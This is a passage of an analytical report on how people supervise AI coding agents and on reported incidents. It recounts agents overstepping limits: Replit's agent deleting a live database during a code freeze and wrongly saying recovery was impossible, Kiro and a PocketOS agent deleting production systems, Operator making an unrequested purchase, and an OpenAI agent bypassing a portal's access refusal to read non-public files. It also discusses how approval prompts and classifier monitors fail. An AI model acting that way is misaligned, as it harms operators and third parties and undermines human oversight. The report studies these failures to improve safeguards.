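A complex task isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Deleting a customer database may take one line of code, while an agent could spend hours on a compiler that nobody will use and do no harm. The 67% therefore doesn't show that people neglect the riskiest work, although a long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong unnoticed.

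### Less supervision, or a different kind?

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code normally needs the user's approval to run a command or change a file, but not to read one. Users can waive this requirement. The product's documentation states that the waiver lasts until the end of the session for file changes, but is permanent for a given command in a given project. Users can also turn on full auto-approval, which removes the wait for permission entirely.

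In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

People may stop checking as they get used to the agent, which would be worrying, but Anthropic's interpretation is that they change how they check. In its view, beginners approve each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

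The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's view, because users who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But the reasons for interrupting weaken this evidence somewhat. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of cases, the user already had enough help to continue alone. These are mostly attempts to get better work from the agent, and few look like someone stopping an unauthorised action. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who is supervising.

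Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, compared with 5% for less experienced users. Anthropic stresses that experienced users interrupt more often, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says they don't intervene much more often. Both are fair, since the rate nearly doubles but 91% of turns still go uninterrupted.

It's also unclear how much individual users changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a user must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. If so, the curve would rise as lighter users dropped out of it, even if nobody's habits changed.

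Interruption also works only if a person has time to react. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 in January, then fell slightly. Someone watching a long task can stop it if the agent strays from the task, but a single command can delete a folder before they can intervene.

The agent's pauses provide another check. Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 12% of the cases where it stopped, it needed credentials or access it didn't have, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These pauses help, but they depend on the model stopping when it should, and they don't reduce what the agent's permissions allow.

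### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%. Anthropic thinks many people approve by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads each one carefully will approve 97%. A user who refuses three of every 100 at random will have the same approval rate but will catch, on average, only 3% of the dangerous requests. The comparison with plans doesn't show how careful users are either, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a better one.

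Researchers can distinguish careful approval from reflex only if they know which requests were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

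The study also tested auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action in the user's place.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Having both checks would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

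This is the most direct evidence available here that approval can mean very little, but the figure for a developer at work is probably higher than 13.6%. The testers had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, and they may have assumed that nothing bad could happen there. Anthropic was also defending its product change from manual approval to auto mode. The artificial setting is less of a problem for the drop from 17% to 5%, because every tester worked in it, but those who had been through more than 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

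People find permission decisions difficult even without fatigue. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 participants decided in invented scenarios which personal data an assistant could share, and many allowed too much or too little. These were stated choices about a hypothetical assistant, so they are weaker evidence than an approval log.

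Approval habits probably also depend on the product. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Claude Code's figures can't be assumed to apply to a product where users can't skip approval requests.

### Standing permission in settings files

Users who tire of permission requests can write a rule that lets the agent run a particular command without asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule by hand, and that the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. It also reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything.

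Anthropic doesn't make clear what the 5% and 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, 48% have given the agent nearly unlimited use of the command line, and almost nobody who writes a rule writes a narrow one. If they are shares of the users with a rule, about 24% of all users have given the agent that much access.

In the same data, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The 62% includes people who clicked only once, even months ago.

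The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub and tallied which commands each file let the agent run without asking for permission.

| Command | Share of files | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| find | 29.0% | Search for files, and run other commands through a built-in option |
| rm | 22.2% | Permanently delete files |
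| curl | 21.3% | Download from any web address, or send data to it |
| git push | 19.7% | Upload code changes to a repository |
| Python | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| Node.js | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| bash | 2.6% | Run any command |

The 2.6% in the last row understates how common practically unlimited access is. A Python program can delete files, send data and start other programs, so an agent allowed to run any Python program can do practically anything the developer's account can do. If UpGuard is right that "find" can also run other commands, at least 29% of the files give the agent nearly unlimited use of the command line. Developers who allowed "find" may well have thought it only searched for files.

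A permission granted on a laptop can also affect code stored elsewhere. UpGuard points out that a rule allowing uploads in a hobby project can let the agent change any repository the developer can change, including an employer's. An attacker who controlled the agent through prompt injection could use the same rule to spread malicious code.

These files are an unrepresentative sample. Developers normally keep them private, so the ones on GitHub come from people who published them by accident or didn't mind sharing them. Claude Code also offers to add a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, so people who never accept the offer may have no file. UpGuard sometimes calls the files "users", although one developer may have published several. Anthropic's telemetry has none of these selection problems, and very broad rules are common there too.

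Only 1.1% of the files, or about 200, contained a rule forbidding anything. UpGuard treats this as a failing, but developers can get by without such rules because, in its normal mode, Claude Code asks about any command that no rule covers. Prohibitions become more useful once a developer has allowed something as broad as Python.

Developers can also write rules such as "never delete files" in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in public files of this kind with Claude Code's built-in controls. Software enforces only the built-in controls, so anyone who counts written rules as safeguards will overestimate how restricted an agent is.

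*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) analysed 10,008 public repositories with agent configuration files and found permission statements in less than 1%. Only 31 matches were genuine, after a manual check removed six false ones, and the paper calls the result indicative because the file formats have no standard way to express a permission. The result is very different from UpGuard's, which came from files whose main purpose is to store permissions. Neither study can show how many developers give their agents broad access.

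### When software answers the requests

OpenAI has replaced many approvals in Codex, its coding agent, with review by a second AI agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work without asking. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

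So a person had three decisions to make instead of 720. The reviewer's approval rate of 99% is higher than the 97% for Claude Code's users, which is another reason not to treat a high rate as proof of inattention. Much of the protection comes from the sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach in the 93% of actions that nobody reviews. The sandbox protects less if users write rules that let commands run outside it, and OpenAI found a "sizable minority" of its staff allowing every command that begins with "python".

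Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. While auto mode is on, it suspends the broadest standing permission rules, so a blanket permission for Python no longer lets a command skip the review.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may be doing riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than average.

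These changes will make approval records harder to interpret. The 97% figure comes from people answering requests, and most users will see far fewer requests under the new default. The agent's permissions stay the same, but a classifier now decides which of them the agent can use. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

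## Documented cases of unintended actions and data exposure

Records of tool calls rarely show whether an action did any harm, but publicly reported incidents do. In some incidents, an agent caused harm using permissions it had. In others, it reached something that its operator or the system's owner never meant it to reach. In a third group, the agent did nothing wrong, and an outsider used access granted to the agent or to another AI product.

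A simple way to classify a case is by whether the agent's own credential allowed the action. If it did, the harm happened within the agent's permissions, even if an administrator mistakenly set them too broadly.

Accidental deletions and stolen tokens require different remedies. Removing an agent's right to delete records can prevent a deletion, but it doesn't protect the agent's token from theft. Requiring approval for every action the agent takes doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token, because the thief can use it without running the agent.

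Surveys usually combine different kinds of incident in one question about incidents "involving" an agent. Suppose that in each of two surveys, 60 of 100 organisations had such an incident. In the first, 50 of the 60 incidents were mistakes by agents with too much access, and in the second, 50 were stolen tokens. Both surveys would produce the same headline figure, but the organisations in the first need to cut permissions and those in the second need to protect their tokens.

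A merged question also does not distinguish the organisation that runs an agent from the one that suffers the harm. Services Australia, the agency behind the country's Medicare website, could truthfully report an agent incident in 2026, although the agent belonged to OpenAI. Changing the permissions of its own agents would not have affected the incident.

| Case | Date | What kind of case it was | Deployed product? |
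|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | 2025 | Harm within permissions | Yes |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | July 2025 | Harm within permissions | Yes |
| Kiro deletes part of an Amazon service | December 2025 | Harm within permissions | Yes, used by the company that makes it |
| Coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | April 2026 | Unclear | Yes |
| Stolen Context.ai tokens open Vercel's systems | Disclosed April 2026 | Outsider used an AI product's access | Yes |
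| OpenAI's agent opens files on a Medicare portal | June 2026 | Agent reached something off limits | No |

### Harm within permissions

The smallest case was an unrequested purchase totaling $31. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, links to a Washington Post article about it. The writer asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. In under ten minutes, Operator had bought a dozen and paid for delivery, so it must have had access to an account with a way to pay. The purchase was a scope violation because the writer had only asked it to find eggs, but the shop had no reason to refuse the order.

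In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit runs a platform where people build software by instructing an agent. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it out in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment.

SFist (2025) reports that the agent disregarded Lemkin's direction to always show proposed changes before making them. Nothing in the software forced it to wait for his approval. The agent also had write access to the production database, which held the real data, while it was doing development work.

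That access probably came with the platform. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and according to Fortune (2025) the company responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. Replit would have had less reason to change the product if Lemkin had chosen a bad setting. It also started work on a planning-only mode, which would let the software enforce a code freeze by allowing users to talk to the agent without putting live code at risk.

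Lemkin found the deletion himself and posted about it, and Masad confirmed it, so the basic facts are unusually well supported. The coverage is less clear about whether the data was recovered. The agent had said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, was impossible. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, while Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". Lemkin probably got the data back, since his own posts are better evidence than that entry, which an AI system wrote.

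Much of the coverage quoted the agent's apparent admission that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text. The agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored.

### Amazon and Kiro

The parties agree on much less in the Kiro case. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, use to track their spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times later linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let AI tools make changes without oversight, and Kiro's solution was to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. PC Gamer's *Reports claim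 an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* adds that the Financial Times had four sources, including a senior AWS employee who said the engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

Amazon publicly blamed the interruption on a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. GeekWire notes that Amazon acknowledged a limited disruption and an error in setting access controls, but not a flaw in the AI tool.

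Amazon is right that the deletion required the excess permission. But an engineer with the same role would still have had to decide that deleting a customer-facing system was a good way to fix a fault, and most engineers presumably wouldn't. Amazon has shown that a person could have done it, but not that a person would have been as likely to. Stein sensibly argues that the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the agent's tools determine whether that leads to harm.

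Gizmodo quotes Amazon as saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" in the outage. That is a weak defence if the agent itself chose the deletion, and Amazon doesn't say in its statement who or what did. Such coincidences are plausible in general, however. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use. If most engineers use an AI tool every week, it will be open during many accidents it didn't cause.

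It's also unclear whether anyone had to approve the change. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage*. The Decoder reports that the tools had operator-level permissions and that peer review wasn't mandatory. Cord Cutters News instead reports, in *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, that several people normally have to approve significant changes, but that this rule didn't apply because Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended.

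These accounts are consistent if sign-off was customary but the software didn't require it from someone with that much access. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards, which supports this reading.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, and Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". According to Gizmodo, the incident didn't affect any "customer-facing AWS service", so the newspaper and Amazon could both be right if something went wrong only inside the company. News outlets disagree about which tool was involved. Outsiders can't resolve the dispute because the Financial Times relied largely on unnamed employees and Amazon has published no log.

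A later report in Fortune (2026) describes internal Amazon documents from March that referred to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. This makes "coincidence" a little harder to accept. But an AI-assisted change could be code that an engineer copied from a chatbot and released herself, so the incidents may not have involved agents with their own permissions.

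### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours.

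A person watching the agent would have had almost no chance of interrupting it in time.

The agent must have had access to both the original data and the backups. Replit's agent made a similar mistake, but the main difference for the customer was that a usable copy survived. A backup that an agent can delete still protects against disk failure, but not against deletion by that agent.

The OECD's summary omits whose credential the agent used and whether anyone intended the agent to have it. If a developer deliberately gave the agent full rights to the database, the agent caused harm while acting within its permissions. If the agent found a key meant for something else, it reached a system that was supposed to be off limits. PocketOS would need to fix different things in each case.

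### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on the public statistics website of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Reuters called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, Cyprus Mail, 2026).

The agent wasn't a deployed product. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*, report that OpenAI said the breach occurred while it was evaluating its models. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls the run a training exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal agent that lacked the usual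 safeguards of public models. It remains uncertain whether the run was for training or evaluation, but none of these accounts suggests a customer was using the agent.

OpenAI had given the agent a research task and access to the internet. The agent had no account or password for the portal, only the access that any visitor has. When the portal refused its request for data, the agent found a way around the refusal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

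OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or personal information. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records, which makes serious harm to patients unlikely. OpenAI mentions that the agent left behind one test file, while the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page says officials reported "files".

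Nobody noticed the breach when it happened, early on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the US, so both dates appear in news reports. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email was sent. Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but he also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

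The account of the agent's contact with other government websites also changed as documents came out. Officials had said that its contact with three other sites involved authorised access to public information, BOL News reported. Information Age's timeline shows that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If that was one of the three sites, the early statement was incomplete. The failed attempt exposed no data, but it suggests that the breach wasn't an isolated action on one poorly protected website.

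This case is weak evidence of how often deployed agents break into systems, since the agent lacked safeguards that customers' agents normally have. But it does show that counting permissions can miss what an agent does, because a list of everything this agent was allowed to do on the portal would have shown only read access to some public statistics.

Incidents in laboratory tests differ from incidents with deployed agents because developers deliberately put unreleased models in situations that may bring out bad behaviour. Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that several companies have disclosed test incidents, and Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands.

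### Stolen access at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications for software developers. In April 2026, it disclosed that intruders had entered its internal systems through an AI product from another company, Context.ai.

Trend Micro, a security company, traces the attack to malware that infected Context.ai in about February. The attackers obtained OAuth tokens that gave Context.ai's product access to users' Google Workspace accounts, which hold a company's email and documents. They used this access to get into Vercel's systems, where they could read settings for some customers' projects.

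Context.ai, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said that Vercel was not a customer but that an intruder appeared to have used a compromised token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. The stolen tokens belonged to users of Context.ai's consumer product, which someone at Vercel had presumably connected to a work account. That person's approval covered the whole connection, so nobody had to approve what the token's holder later did with it.

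There is no sign that an AI model did anything wrong here. If the employee had given a calendar app the same access and thieves had stolen from its maker, the result would have been the same. The case is good evidence of the risk of connecting AI products to work accounts, but it doesn't show how agents behave.

Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud systems in March and blocked the access. The likely theft of tokens emerged only later. Blocking an intruder doesn't cancel tokens the intruder has already copied.

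The extent of the damage is still uncertain. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a known hacking group, claimed responsibility and offered the data for $2 million, but a seller has reason to exaggerate. According to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, Vercel, which has reason to play down the breach, says that the intruders exposed "non-sensitive" environment variables and that it has no evidence they read the sensitive ones.

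Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include keys and passwords. "Non-sensitive" describes how the values were labelled, and a customer may have given a database password the wrong label. VPN Central recommends that customers replace these values, which would be pointless unless some of them were working credentials.

TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, along with some breached customer accounts that seemed unrelated to the April incident. Without that distinction, someone summarizing the incident later could easily blame the AI product for all of them.

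### Would one change have stopped Kiro?

According to reports, Kiro was working with an engineer's permissions when it deleted a live environment to fix a fault. Amazon and its critics agree that those permissions were too broad.

| Single change | Would it have prevented the deletion? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permission | Yes, if the role couldn't delete the environment | The real settings may differ from the intended ones |
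| Separate identity for Kiro | Not on its own | An administrator could give it the same broad role |
| Enforced approval by a colleague | Probably | The colleague might approve without reading |
| Short-lived credential | No | The deletion could happen while the credential was valid |

With a narrower role, Kiro could have inspected the environment and changed its settings, but the system would have blocked any attempt to delete it, whatever the model decided and whether or not anyone was paying attention. If the environment needed rebuilding, an engineer could have done it by hand.

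Amazon apparently thought it already had this protection. It says the role was misconfigured, which implies that someone had intended a narrower one. Narrow permissions work only if someone checks what the system actually allows, ideally by trying a forbidden action in a test copy and confirming that the system blocks it.

Giving the agent its own identity wouldn't have stopped the deletion if an administrator had copied the engineer's role to it. But it would have separated the agent's actions from the engineer's in the log, so Amazon could have shown whether its agent's involvement was a coincidence.

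How much protection approval offers depends heavily on who gives it. If Kiro asks the engineer who started it, that engineer wants the fault fixed and may already trust the plan. A colleague has less reason to hurry. Even so, most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, though a colleague reviewing a change to a live Amazon service would surely take more care. Unlike a narrower role, peer review can catch a mistake even when nobody knows the role is wrong.

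A short-lived credential would not have helped, because the engineers were knowingly using the agent at the time and its access would still have been valid.

The narrower permission is therefore the best single change, and enforced peer review is the second best. This ranking assumes Kiro would have stopped when the system refused the deletion, but the Medicare agent didn't stop at a refusal. Removing only the right to delete also might not have been enough if the role had let Kiro overwrite the environment with an empty one.

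The ranking would be different in the Vercel case. Peer review of an agent's actions would have been useless, because the thief didn't need the agent. A token that expired quickly would have helped if the thief waited days to use it and couldn't renew it. Narrower access would still have helped most, because a token that opened only one person's calendar would have been a much less useful way into the company.

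### What incident databases record about permissions

Two public databases are the obvious places to look for more cases, but neither is much use for sorting them by permission.

The OECD has a monitor that gathers news reports about AI and uses AI to describe and classify them. Each entry lists the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the AI system's task. It has no field for the agent's permissions, the identity it used, who granted the access or whether anyone had to approve the action. The linked articles may include some of these facts, but a researcher would have to read them one by one.

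The monitor also includes entries that aren't incidents. The OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* summarises a report in which 32% of organisations had API-related breaches. The monitor classifies it as a "hazard", meaning that harm could plausibly follow, which fits its definitions. But anyone who counts entries about agents without checking the labels will mix statistics with events.

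The AI Incident Database names the developer and deployer of each system and the parties harmed. Its page on AI agent systems lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer in the Medicare case. This is reasonable because OpenAI was running the agent, but a researcher who filtered for "deployers" could mistake a model under evaluation for a product in use. The case summary says that the agent bypassed access blocks and opened non-public files, so a reader can work out the classification from the description.

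In a round-up for February to April 2026, the database's editors counted seven failures of agents or workflow tools and five cases of cybersecurity or misuse. They sorted cases that could belong to both groups by whether they were mainly ordinary failures or attacks. This roughly separates attacks by outsiders from malfunctions of agents, but it doesn't separate agents that misused their own permissions from agents that got around someone else's.

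The number of entries is also a poor measure of the number of events, because the database treats a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as a "variant" of the first one reported and doesn't list it separately. If the same agent deleted ten customers' databases in the same way, all ten deletions could appear as one entry.

Better records would need information from the companies involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. To classify the PocketOS case, an investigator would need to know only which credential the agent used, what that credential allowed, who had provided it and why. PocketOS could probably supply these details in a paragraph.

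### Selection, rates and one-sided accounts

The known cases became public because Lemkin posted his screenshots on X, Amazon employees talked to a newspaper, and someone was trying to sell the data in the Vercel case. A company whose agent deletes a test database has no reason to tell anyone if it can restore the database quickly.

Some kinds of harm are also easier to notice. A missing database stops the business, so somebody investigates within hours, but everything keeps working when an agent reads salary files it didn't need. The public cases therefore probably overrepresent deletions relative to quiet disclosures. They also lean towards software development, though this is partly because companies use agents most there.

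Much of the evidence available to outsiders is what AI developers choose to publish. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled a set of incidents that includes 24 from public sources, most of which it believes happened during real use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows that 21 of the 24 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect how much each company publishes rather than how often its models misbehave. METR also found that the public material often contained very little information, which made the incidents harder to grade.

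In September 2026, OpenAI began a more regular system for reporting model misalignment, with six reports and a voluntary framework for deciding what to disclose. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* should make the company's reports more consistent. But OpenAI still selects the cases, and excessive permissions granted by a customer may not count as a fault in the model.

The number of public cases is a very poor guide to how often incidents occur. The AI Incident Database recorded seven agent and workflow failures in three months, a pace of 28 a year. In VentureBeat's survey, 18% of organisations reported a confirmed agent incident in the past year. If that were true of the 85,250 large US and UK firms in Gravitee's estimate, about 15,300 of them would have had one, roughly 550 for every entry in the database. VentureBeat's sample is too weak to take that ratio literally, but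 even if its rate were ten times too high, there would be more than 50 organisations for every entry.

The database also can't show whether agents are becoming safer. If companies run twice as many agents next year and the number of cases doubles, the rate per agent hasn't changed. The count could also fall while the rate rises if journalists lose interest. To calculate a rate, researchers would need a count of incidents that didn't depend on publicity, and the number of agents or, preferably, of actions.

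Many cases also depend on the account of whoever holds the logs. OpenAI can see what its agent did on the Medicare portal, and Australian investigators can check parts of that against the server. Amazon's critics have no similar evidence. The Replit case is stronger because the customer and the company, who had reason to disagree, both said that the agent deleted live data. Their agreement establishes that a deployed agent can ignore an instruction to wait and use a permission it still has, but not how often this happens.
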